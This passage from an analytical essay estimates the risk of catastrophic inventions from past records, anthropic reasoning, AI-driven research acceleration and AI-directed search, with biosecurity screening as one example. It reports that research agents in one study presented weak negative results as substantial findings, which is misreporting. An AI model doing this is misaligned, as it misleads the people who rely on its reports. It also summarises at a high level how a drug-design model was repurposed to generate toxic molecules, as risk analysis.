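However small *a* is, a Beta prior gives no probability to the share being exactly zero. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* argues that even in Laplace's time, "the sun always rises" was a special possibility that deserved extra weight. Similarly, the laws of nature may rule out a black ball.

Suppose somebody gives this a prior probability of one half, and otherwise keeps the uniform prior. Let *N* = *m* = 1,000.

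1. A safe urn produces a thousand harmless draws with certainty. An urn with an unknown share of black balls produces them with a probability of 1/1,001.
2. The two possibilities started out equal, so the chance that the urn contains black balls is now (1/1,001)/(1 + 1/1,001) = 1/1,002, or about 0.1 per cent.
3. If it does contain them, the chance of at least one in the next thousand draws is 1,000/2,001, or about 50 per cent.
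4. The overall risk is 1/1,002 × 1,000/2,001, or about 0.05 per cent.

Now let *N* = *m* = 10.

1. The urn with an unknown share of black balls produces ten harmless draws with a probability of 1/11.
2. The chance that the urn contains black balls is (1/11)/(1 + 1/11) = 1/12, or about 8.3 per cent.
3. If it does, the chance of at least one in the next ten draws is 10/21, or about 48 per cent.
4. The overall risk is 1/12 × 10/21, or about 4 per cent.

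Both calculations could describe the same history, which one analyst divides into a thousand inventions and another into ten great technologies. In both, the number of future draws equals the number of past draws, but the risks differ by a factor of 80, so the estimate again depends on what counts as one draw.

For a single further draw, the same reasoning gives a risk of 1/(*N* + 2)², which matches a rule by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. According to *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession*, this rule gives more intuitive predictions than Laplace's. That may be true for the sunrise, but for the urn, the rule gives a low risk because of a strange assumption that if there are any black balls, they probably make up a large share. A thousand harmless draws are very strong evidence against an urn like that, but not against an urn with one black ball in a million.

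If the dangerous half of the prior uses *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 1 instead, the risk is about 2.2 per cent with a thousand draws and 2.8 per cent with ten, so the choice of unit barely affects it. The harmless draws are also much weaker evidence against black balls. The chance that the urn contains any falls from 50 per cent to 32 per cent after a thousand harmless draws, or to 43 per cent after ten. Someone who began undecided about the hypothesis should therefore doubt it somewhat more because of the record, but should not dismiss it.

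### Estimating the chance of an unseen kind

Statisticians have another way to estimate the chance of something that has never appeared. Alan Turing devised it during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation belongs to a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. Many kinds seen only once are a sign that there are more to find. If a naturalist has caught 100 butterflies, and 12 are the only members of their species in the collection, the chance that the next one belongs to a new species is about 12 per cent.

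For black balls, the estimated chance that the next invention will be of a new kind depends almost entirely on how we sort inventions into kinds. If every invention is its own kind, every kind has appeared exactly once and the estimate is 100 per cent, which was already obvious. If the only kinds are black and not black, no kind has appeared exactly once and the estimate is zero, which only restates that nobody has seen a black ball.

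One could sort harmful inventions by how they cause harm, such as poison, explosion or infection. If ten of 200 harmful inventions each used a mechanism found in none of the others, the next harmful invention would have about a 5 per cent chance of working in an entirely new way. Most new mechanisms of harm will not destroy civilization, however, and the record has no example from which to estimate how many would. The figure is therefore at best a rough upper limit on the chance that the next harmful invention is a black ball that works in a new way. It does not cover black balls that are cheaper versions of something familiar. The method also assumes that inventions keep coming from the same population, which is doubtful if one discovery makes others possible.

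### Would anyone be left to notice?

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that the historical record makes extinction-level catastrophes look rarer than they are, because people can only observe histories in which humanity survived. In their simplest example, a giant volcanic eruption has a 50 per cent chance of happening in some period, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Half of all possible histories have no eruption, 5 per cent have an eruption and survivors, and the other 45 per cent have nobody left. Among the histories in which humanity survives, only 5 in 55, or about 9 per cent, contain an eruption, while the true chance is 5.5 times as high.

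As the chance of survival approaches zero, this factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we cannot use history to estimate with any confidence the probability of events that would certainly extinguish humanity. They mainly discuss natural hazards, but if they are right, the absence of a black ball so far would be no evidence against one that kills everybody.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is itself evidence. In a simple example, people draw from one of two urns that seem equally likely at first. One urn is safe, and each draw from the other has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction. After 500 draws, survivors have the same record whichever urn they drew from, so the record alone doesn't help them tell which it was. But they were certain to survive if the urn was safe, and had only about a 0.7 per cent chance if it was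 dangerous. Once they take into account that they are alive, the probability that they have the dangerous urn falls from 50 per cent to about 0.7 per cent. They would get the same answer by ignoring the fact that only survivors can examine the record and treating it like a series of coin flips.

The same applies to the volcano. Given that people have survived, the record probably contains fewer eruptions than the true rate would predict, which is a reason to raise the estimated rate. But long survival is more likely if eruptions are rare, which is a reason to lower it. Thomas shows that the two corrections cancel, and that Ćirković and colleagues made only the first.

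*Against Anthropic Shadow* illustrates the point with Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000, and the player does not know which is which. A player who survives the first round should keep the same gun for the second. Always keeping the gun gives about a 50 per cent chance of surviving both rounds, while always switching gives about one chance in a thousand. The difference arises because survival is evidence that the player holds the safer gun.

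The dispute is not entirely settled, because it depends on how people should reason when the number of observers is uncertain. Thomas acknowledges that his assumptions about this are controversial. But *Against Anthropic Shadow* could make the original argument work only by assuming that there are very many inhabited planets and that people should compare themselves only with observers at the same point in their planet's history. This seems too narrow a basis for disregarding the record.

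The disagreement matters for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state that would destroy everything it reached. Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle accelerators are safe because cosmic rays have produced more violent collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or Moon. Ćirković and colleagues object that nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction. If Thomas is right, the Earth's survival is still evidence of safety. It is also uncertain whether the danger exists at all. In the expert survey *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025), 11 of 20 respondents gave a zero chance that even arbitrarily advanced technology could cause such a decay, assuming that the vacuum is not fully stable. One who answered 50 per cent said the question required pure speculation.

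The problem is much smaller for Bostrom's ordinary hypothesis, because a disaster that killed 15 per cent of the world's population would leave 85 per cent to remember it. Even if we treat the lost observers as a 15 per cent chance that nobody is left, the formula behind the factor of 5.5 gives a factor of only 1.09. The absence of such a disaster from the modern record is therefore genuine evidence, since a lack of surviving witnesses can't explain it.

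### Are past draws a fair sample?

Every calculation so far has assumed that old and new draws are alike. This assumption, called *exchangeability*, means that the probability of a sequence depends on how many black balls it contains, not on when they appear. Zabell notes, as Broad had before him, that someone counting black ravens sees only the ravens nearby. Similarly, past inventions come from the part of the urn that people could reach with the knowledge and tools they had.

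That part did not contain gene synthesis or nuclear physics until recently. A new kind of plough or loom could hardly have killed a billion people, so thousands of harmless ones are weak evidence about engineered viruses. If only the latest tenth of the draws is comparable to what comes next, *N* is ten times smaller and *m*/*N* ten times larger, which has the same effect on the estimate as a tenfold increase in the rate of discovery. With *a* = 0.1, for example, a risk of about 1 per cent becomes 6.7 per cent.

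The danger might also rise gradually. Suppose the chance that a draw is black doubles every hundred draws. If the first hundred draws count as 1 unit of exposure, the second hundred count as 2 and the tenth hundred as 512. The first thousand draws then total 1,023 units, and the next hundred alone count as 1,024. The time-invariant formula gives a risk of about 50 per cent over those next hundred draws, compared with 9 per cent if every draw were equally likely to be black. A longer history would make almost no difference, because the early draws count for so little. Nobody has shown that danger grows at any such rate, and new protections may partly offset it, but even a modest upward trend makes most of the record less reassuring than its length suggests.

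*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) assumes that a "time of perils" begins suddenly at some future date. The paper makes this assumption for convenience and allows that the real danger may rise gradually. If the start is sudden, harmless discoveries made before it are almost no evidence about the danger of those made after it.

Natural risks have a much longer record than technological ones, which allows a stronger conclusion. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) inferred from the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years that the annual chance of extinction from natural causes is likely below 1 in 87,000. This bound includes causes that nobody has identified, so it also limits the catch-all entry for natural risks.

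Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also checked whether the need for observers distorts the result. In their simplest model, where intelligent observers arise through a single chance event, it shifts the limit by less than a factor of two, even if that event is extremely unlikely in any given year. The shift is small because, in a world with frequent extinctions, the species that produced observers would mostly have done so early, and those observers would see a short past. The distortion is larger if observers need several such events in a row, or if the event becomes more likely over time. The limit fails if observers need an almost fixed amount of time to develop, which the team considers implausible.

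They stress that the limit holds only for risks that have stayed constant or declined. The comparable record for the dangers of the nuclear age is about 81 years long. By the standard that puts the limit for natural extinction at 1 in 87,000 a year, 81 years without a catastrophe rules out only rates above about 2.8 per cent a year. A rate just below that would still mean a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe each decade.

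Even within those 81 years, a count of catastrophes leaves out near misses. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 were "somewhere between one out of three and even". If he was roughly right, the world came close to nuclear war, yet nuclear weapons are counted as a ball that was not black. It may be too early to count them that way, because people can see an invention's benefits at once but may have to wait decades to learn whether it destroys them. The newest and most powerful technologies are the most similar to future ones, and people have had the least time to learn whether they are black balls.

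Humans also directed almost all of the searches behind this record. If AI systems increasingly choose what to look for, the record is evidence about what they will draw only to the extent that they search the same parts of the urn.

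## How much AI speeds up discovery

The estimates based on past draws assumed, as an example, a tenfold rise in the number of draws. The best-known argument that AI could cause a rise that large is in MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think it more likely than not that AI will drive a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. To illustrate the pace, they imagine the years after 1925 happening ten times faster. At that speed, about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic bomb test.

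### Growth in research effort

Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers it would take to contribute as much, and estimate that it grows about 25-fold a year. That figure is the product of two others:

- AI companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power for running models each year.
- Running a model of a given ability becomes about ten times cheaper each year. In late 2022 a million tokens (short pieces of text) from GPT-3.5 cost $20, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04.

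The falling cost is roughly in line with progress in training. Each year, the largest training runs use about 4.5 times as much computation, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same result to about a third. Together, these make more than a tenfold improvement a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume all of this improvement goes into running more copies. They expect research effort would grow even faster if some of it went into smarter models.

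While AI contributes very little to research, this growth hardly affects the total. It starts to dominate at parity, when AI systems can collectively do almost all the thinking that research requires. If AI effort began at 1 per cent of the human total, 25-fold annual growth would bring it level with human effort in less than a year and a half. That calculation assumes AI systems can already do the work and are just too few, so the date of parity depends mostly on when they become capable enough. One version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls parity with the best human researchers fairly likely "within the coming decade or two", and another calls it fairly likely "within the coming years".

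### From effort to progress

Economists give two reasons why progress does not rise in proportion to research effort. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work ("stepping on toes"), and they find the easy ideas first, which makes later ones more expensive ("fishing out"). MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard model from growth economics that includes both effects:

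growth rate of technology = α × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75, so a hundred times the effort in the same year produces about 32 times the progress. They set β at 2.4, so each time technology doubles, the same effort produces about a fifth of the growth it did before. If human effort keeps growing by 4 per cent a year, technology grows by 0.75 × 4/2.4 = 1.25 per cent a year. A century of progress in this model therefore raises technology to about three and a half times its starting level.

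The effort needed to fit that century into a decade follows in three steps.

1. To make technology grow ten times as fast, effort must jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5.
2. To keep up that pace while ideas get harder to find, effort must then grow ten times as fast as it used to, by 40 per cent a year. Over ten years that is a factor of about 29.
3. Multiplying the two gives about 620.

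A steady rise of that size means roughly doubling effort every year. In the conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing by the time of parity and AI does not speed up its own improvement. MacAskill and Moorhouse still expect AI research effort to grow fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. In their model, this growth produces more than 300 years of progress.

### Which inputs carry the result

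The two kinds of diminishing returns matter little. β does not appear in the three steps because it slows the ordinary century as much as the compressed one. λ affects only the initial jump. The required rise in effort would be about 2,900-fold if λ were 0.5 and about 290,000-fold if it were 0.25, both far below ten million.

The growth rate of AI effort matters more, but the argument would still hold if that rate were lower than projected. AI effort needs to double each year, and in the conservative scenario it grows fivefold. Growth in the supply of chips has not slowed since the paper appeared. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year.

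Two assumptions carry most of the weight. One is that parity arrives, since a very large number of AI researchers who all lack the same necessary skill would not make up for it. The other is that thinking can stand in for everything else research uses. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse replace their formula with one in which the pace of progress rises only with the logarithm of effort. The economist Phil Trammell suggested it to them as a way to represent research in which the tasks that people can do side by side run out, and the rest have to wait for one another. With the same starting value of 0.75, and *m* for the factor by which effort has grown, the speed-up is

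1 + 0.75 × ln(*m*).

For a ten million-fold rise in effort, this formula gives a speed-up of about 13. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that on this formula "the case no longer seems clear", especially since it ignores fishing out, the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. The case is weaker than the figure of 13 suggests, because progress reaches that pace only at the end of the decade. If effort grows at a steady rate to ten million times its starting level, the average speed-up is about 7, and the decade contains about 70 years of progress, or fewer with fishing out.

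The same growth in AI effort therefore produces either 300 years of progress or fewer than 70. The difference comes from the shape of a curve at levels of effort up to ten million times today's, where nobody has any data.

### Where research has to wait

The simplest bottleneck is a step that AI cannot speed up. Suppose a new medicine takes four years of design and analysis and six years of trials. If AI makes design and analysis ten times as fast, the medicine arrives after 6.4 years instead of ten, a speed-up of 1.6 times. If AI makes design and analysis instantaneous, the speed-up is still only 1.7 times.

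Waiting for experiments to finish delays results more than it reduces the number that arrive each year. Ten trials run at once take as long as one and produce ten results, if there are enough patients, laboratories and money. Since the rate multiplier counts draws per year, it depends more on how many experiments can run in parallel than on how long each one takes. That capacity consists of equipment, pilot plants and skilled workers, and it grows slowly compared with software. Robots might eventually do the manual work. MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots in 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person, although they expected rapid improvement.

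Regulation also adds delays, even in an emergency. In 2020, advisers to the American drug regulator met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a rule requiring 15 days' public notice of such meetings may have contributed to the delay. Political resistance can also slow the growth of AI itself. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

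A shortage of data, like a shortage of laboratories, can limit how much AI speeds up discovery. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has produced more than 200 million predictions. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed 80 years to match what it did in one year. But AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades determining. In a field with no such archive, somebody would first have to do the experiments. A predicted structure also leaves out much of what a drug designer needs to know, so an 80-fold speed-up in finding structures does not imply an equal speed-up in developing medicines.

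MacAskill and Moorhouse accept these limits but argue that they are not severe enough to prevent a large speed-up. If researchers had almost unlimited thinking available, they could spend the equivalent of millions of years choosing the most informative experiments and analysing the results. They could also reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. To allow for physical limits, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required growth in effort from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, which is still a thousand times less than the growth in their conservative scenario. They are surely right that more thinking would partly make up for physical limits, but the extra factor of ten is an assumption, and under the logarithmic formula it might have to be much larger.

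They also argue that overall progress is an average, so enough progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could add up to a century's worth even if medicine and particle physics stood still. They acknowledge in a footnote that this does not translate directly into economic progress, because a sector that becomes much more productive can shrink as a share of the economy if people want little more of what it makes. The average is also of limited use for the urn model, since a hundred years of new theorems in a decade would barely change the risk from engineered pathogens if virology advanced at its usual pace.

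### Mathematics

AI will probably speed up discovery first where people can check results quickly and cheaply. An AI system can try thousands of approaches to a proof if software rejects the wrong ones, but it may take years to learn that an idea about a drug is wrong. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think rapid progress is more likely in software, games and mathematics than in messier fields, at least in the near term.

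The best-documented test so far, described in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), uses problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of these problems, chose 68 of the 652 still unsolved in August 2026, looking for those that seemed most difficult and significant. An AI system has to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. Each of five models got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

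GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more. The attempts, including the failures, cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. The test may understate the models' mathematical ability, because translating a proof into Lean can be a huge task. One earlier proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

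The number rose quickly after that. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. Many of those solutions came at once, in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Nobody knows how many of the 68 problems mathematicians would have solved in the same three months without AI. At an assumed rate of five a year, which seems generous for such difficult problems, 17 is almost 14 times the expected number.

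That pace may not last. A new method can quickly solve the problems that suit it and then slow down, and 51 of the 68 problems were still open. Human checking can also limit the pace. When OpenAI announced ten Lean-checked results from Astra in August, SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that mathematicians still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the original problem.

The effect on mathematics as a whole appears much smaller. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the share of mathematics preprints whose authors acknowledge using AI rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August. Only 6 per cent of preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. If none of the papers acknowledging AI would exist without it, AI has multiplied the number of preprints by 1/0.75, or about 1.3. Counting only the papers with a substantial AI contribution gives 1.06.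 The true figure could be higher if many authors use AI without mentioning it, but most papers acknowledging AI would probably have appeared anyway.

### Laboratory science

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude model had led the discovery of a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, about 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA sequences for unusual examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. They picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme, an arrangement that resembles the CRISPR system used in gene editing.

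Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist would need weeks or months for such an analysis. Assuming a month, the agents were about 34 times as fast. But the analysis was only one step, and human scientists carried out all the experiments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, which also says the system's function is still unknown. The results have not been peer-reviewed, and Scripps News reports that some outside experts called the finding early and incremental.

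The finding may not have been new either. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says he and his colleagues had studied the same system for four years and found the pattern more than a year earlier. They had not published, but they had shared key findings with Claude while using it for code and manuscripts. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he suggests that Anthropic may have used this material to train later models. Anthropic replies that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists cannot access them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports no established evidence that the company used his work.

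Even if Anthropic is entirely right, the gain in time is modest. The Copenhagen group already had the finding and would presumably have published it, so AI only made the discovery public sooner. If AI saves a month in a four-year project, the project finishes only 2 per cent sooner. The agents' speed would matter more if laboratories could follow up thousands of leads at once, but people can examine only a few closely, as the final selection of 20 candidates illustrates.

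Biologists nonetheless use AI widely. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that 17 per cent of biology preprints acknowledge the use of a language model, almost as many as acknowledge specialized tools such as AlphaFold. An acknowledgement can mean anything from help with wording to help with the central idea, so this is better evidence that biologists use AI than that AI speeds up their discoveries.

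### AI research

Faster progress in AI research could speed up discovery in all other fields. AI research should also be one of the easier fields to automate, because it needs little physical equipment apart from computers.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could handle a whole research project. They took two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for the conference.

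The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both resulting papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They tested ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. When automated reviewers criticized the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing the design. They left more than half of their model-use budget unspent.

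Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written what they were reading. Conference reviews are also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that a second committee would reject about half of the accepted papers. Still, the authors' complaint that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence is more than a matter of taste, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made almost all of the same mistakes on one of the questions. Stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

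Their result bears directly on parity, because if agents lack the judgement to see when an approach has failed, running 25 times as many of them will produce many more failed projects. The growth figures in the century-in-a-decade argument count as research effort only once that judgement improves.

Cunningham and colleagues examine whether AI already improves AI research enough for progress to accelerate without more people, computing power or data. Their estimate has three parts.

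1. In the past, both research effort and the efficiency of algorithms roughly tripled each year, so a given percentage rise in effort brings about the same percentage rise in efficiency.
2. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rises by about 6.5 points each time efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, one point on the index must therefore raise research effort by about 1/6.5, or 15 per cent.

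For comparison, they use a survey in which Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when such tools had little or no clear effect. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, well short of 15 per cent. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which works out to 2 to 4 per cent per point.

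This is some evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration so far, but it rests on self-reports and on a parameter for which Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence. They also think the effect per point is rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that self-amplifying progress can begin before anyone sees an acceleration, and that progress can be fast without being self-amplifying. The pace of progress alone therefore cannot show whether self-amplification has begun.

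Total research effort also grows less than researchers' productivity, because research needs computing power as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If we use that share as the exponent, as their model suggests for small changes, doubling researchers' productivity multiplies total research effort by 2^(1/3), or 1.26. Multiplying productivity by 1.4 to 4 multiplies research effort by about 1.1 to 1.6.

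### A range for the rate multiplier

Of the figures for the present, only the first in the table, from Demirer and colleagues' study of GitHub, rests on a comparison group.

| What is counted | Rate multiplier in 2026 | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Software releases by developers who adopted AI tools | 1.3 | Measured against matched developers |
| Mathematics preprints | 1.3 at most, if authors acknowledge AI use | Calculated from acknowledgements |
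| Research effort in AI companies | 1.1–1.6 | Calculated from self-reported productivity |
| 68 selected Erdős problems | About 14 for three months | Counted, but against an assumed human rate |

For technology as a whole, a defensible estimate today is that AI multiplies the speed of discovery by 1 to 1.3. The top of that range is the measured effect in software, and fields that depend on laboratories or factories are probably closer to the bottom. AI research itself may be somewhat above the range. The Erdős problems show that the multiplier can be far higher for a narrow class of discoveries that a computer can check.

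The projections cover a much wider range, and most of them depend on parity:

| Assumption | Average rate multiplier over a decade |
|---|---|
| AI takes over half of the work in research and the other half stays as slow as now | Below 2 |
| Parity, with progress rising as the logarithm of effort | Below 7 |
| Parity, with effort doubling each year in MacAskill and Moorhouse's main model | About 10 |
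| Parity, with their conservative fivefold growth each year | About 30 |

Forecasters have been more cautious about the next few years. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that the growth of effective computing power in AI would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of prediction, gave a median of 8 per cent. Effective computing power combines hardware with better algorithms, so these forecasts are about AI progress, not science in general.

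A tenfold multiplier is thus a reasonable projection for a world in which AI can do nearly all the thinking in research, but it is several times too high for the present. Under the prior in which *a* = 0.1, the risk over a period that would normally add a tenth as many draws as all of history is 0.95 per cent without any speedup. A multiplier of 1.3 raises that risk to about 1.2 per cent, and a multiplier of ten raises it to 6.7 per cent.

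## How AI-directed search changes what is found

An AI system that looks for a new drug proposes candidates, scores them against an objective, keeps the best, and repeats the process with variations on those. This search is selective, but every estimate of risk so far has been based on the assumption that AI draws from the urn as people always have, only faster.

*Artificial intelligence in healthcare and medicine* gives the example of an AI that screened millions of chemical structures against bacterial targets and identified a new antibiotic candidate within weeks. Other systems search for ideas in the same way. One is Co-Scientist, which Tang and Yang (2026) tested among other designs in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*. Its agents write competing hypotheses, rank them in a tournament and rework the winners.

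### Textures as clues

Bostrom wants researchers to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, a principle he calls differential technological development. They can do this only if they have some clue about whether a technology is dangerous before they discover it. Bostrom therefore added textures to the balls in his urn of possible inventions, to represent clues to a ball's colour before it is drawn.

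It is sometimes easy to tell in advance whether a technology is likely to be harmful or protective. Bostrom advises against working on bioweapons, or on forms of geoengineering that would let random individuals change the climate. He would think twice before speeding up DNA synthesis machines, and he favours better monitoring of disease outbreaks. Other technologies show little sign of danger in advance. In his hypothetical "easy nukes" scenario, the method would have seemed like any other nuclear physics before anyone had done the experiments.

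The objective of an AI search determines which properties the search selects for, so it can affect how often the search finds something dangerous, even if nobody had danger in mind when writing it. If the objective rewards a property that tends to accompany danger, a larger share of what the search finds will be dangerous than in a random sample, and a smaller share if the property tends to accompany safety.

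### The selection multiplier

The selection multiplier measures this effect:

selection multiplier = dangerous share of draws under AI-directed search ÷ dangerous share without it

Suppose a program generates a million candidate molecules. The figures here are invented.

1. One candidate in 10,000 is dangerous, which makes 100 in total.
2. The search keeps the most potent 1 per cent, or 10,000 candidates.
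3. Half of the dangerous candidates are potent enough to be among them, which makes 50.
4. The dangerous share is now 50 in 10,000, or 1 in 200. The selection multiplier is 50.
5. A screen then removes 98 per cent of the dangerous candidates and none of the others. One dangerous candidate remains among 9,951, and the multiplier is back to about 1.

Before screening, the multiplier is the fraction of dangerous candidates that the search keeps divided by the fraction of all candidates that it keeps, which is 0.5/0.01 = 50. If potency were unrelated to danger, the search would also keep 1 per cent of the dangerous candidates, and the multiplier would be 1. If the search kept only 0.1 per cent of them, the multiplier would be 0.1.

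The search in this example halves the number of dangerous candidates, from 100 in the original million to 50 in the shortlist, but raises their share from 0.01% to 0.5%. The share matters because a laboratory can make and test only a limited number of candidates. A random 100 would include an average of 0.01 dangerous candidates if drawn from the original million and 0.5 if drawn from the shortlist.

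A second round of selection can make a screen inadequate. Suppose the search keeps the most potent 1 per cent of its unscreened shortlist, and half of the dangerous candidates survive again. Of the 100 candidates that remain, 25 are dangerous, a multiplier of 2,500. The screen that was good enough after one round would leave a multiplier of about 66. To bring the multiplier back to 1, the screen would have to remove about 99.97 per cent of the dangerous candidates.

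These figures compare the search with a random sample, but human researchers don't choose at random. Chemists, for example, have always preferred potent molecules. If a human team's shortlist would have had ten times the original pool's share of dangerous candidates, AI has raised that share only fivefold, from ten times the pool's share to 50 times. Estimates based on past draws should be adjusted using this comparison with human researchers, because people directed those draws. It usually shows a smaller increase than a comparison with random sampling.

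### Why the multiplier may be high

Power and danger often go together. A drug that is potent at a tiny dose can also be a strong poison, and a battery that stores more energy can burn more fiercely. The link is far from universal, since a better smoke detector is no more dangerous, but many of the properties that people ask a search to maximize give power over living things or matter.

A larger search also tends to find more extreme candidates. Suppose the strength of some effect follows a normal distribution and becomes dangerous at four standard deviations above the average, a level that about 1 candidate in 32,000 exceeds. If a team examines 100 candidates, the strongest will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the chance that any of them is dangerous is about 0.3 per cent. If it examines a million, the strongest will on average be almost 4.9 standard deviations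 above the average, and about 32 candidates can be expected to be dangerous. A search of that size that simply selects the strongest candidate will almost certainly select a dangerous one.

In practice, the search ranks candidates by predicted strength. The highest predictions are disproportionately overestimates, because overestimating a candidate moves it up the ranking. Many of the top-ranked candidates would therefore turn out to be ordinary when tested in the laboratory. This lowers the multiplier, but by less as the predictions improve.

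The multiplier can be much higher if someone is searching for something dangerous. Fabio Urbina and colleagues showed this in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022). They worked at a small American company whose AI system for designing medicines normally penalized predicted toxicity. For a conference on the misuse of new technology, they changed the system to reward it instead. In less than six hours, the system generated about 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons and molecules that appeared to be new.

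Nobody made any of the molecules, so the experiment did not test how many would have worked as predicted or how hard they would have been to produce. It showed that a tool for avoiding harmful molecules can also be used to find them if the user changes its objective. The more accurately a system predicts toxicity, the more useful it is for both purposes. Urbina and colleagues recommended controls on access to such models and better ethical training for scientists.

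The same problem has since become a concern in biology. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* describes how researchers can use AI-designed proteins to detect dangerous agents and treat infections, and notes that some groups have already designed proteins that bind to influenza viruses or the virus that causes COVID-19. It also warns that people could use the same models to create harmful designs. A protein-design model's selection multiplier therefore depends on how it is used.

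A few hostile users can dominate the average. Suppose that people looking for something harmful run one search in a thousand, and half of what they find is dangerous. Everybody else's searches find something dangerous 1 time in 10,000, as before. If each search yields the same number of results, the overall dangerous share is

0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0006,

or six times the original share, although 99.9 per cent of searches are no more dangerous than they were.

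### What screening can remove

Designers can build a screen into the search, as drug developers do when they penalize predicted toxicity, so that the next round starts from safer candidates. Manufacturers can also screen designs before producing them, as many companies that make DNA to order do.

*Beyond sequence similarity* explains that biosecurity screening is meant to rule out any biological danger, but in practice mostly rules out close resemblance to known dangers. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, found that updated screening software is effective against what widely used AI design tools can currently produce, but would fail if future tools could design working proteins with very little resemblance to known hazards. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* suggests that screening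 may prevent widespread access to credible pandemic agents for many years, even as advances in protein design gradually undermine it.

More fundamentally, a screen based on resemblance to known hazards can miss unforeseen ones. If 45 of the 50 dangerous candidates on the shortlist resemble known hazards and five do not, a screen that removes 98 per cent of the first group and none of the second leaves an average of 5.9 dangerous candidates. The multiplier falls from 50 to about 6, which is a large improvement, but the unlisted hazards rise from 10 per cent of the danger to 85 per cent. A test using only known hazards would not reveal this problem, because the screen removes nearly all of them.

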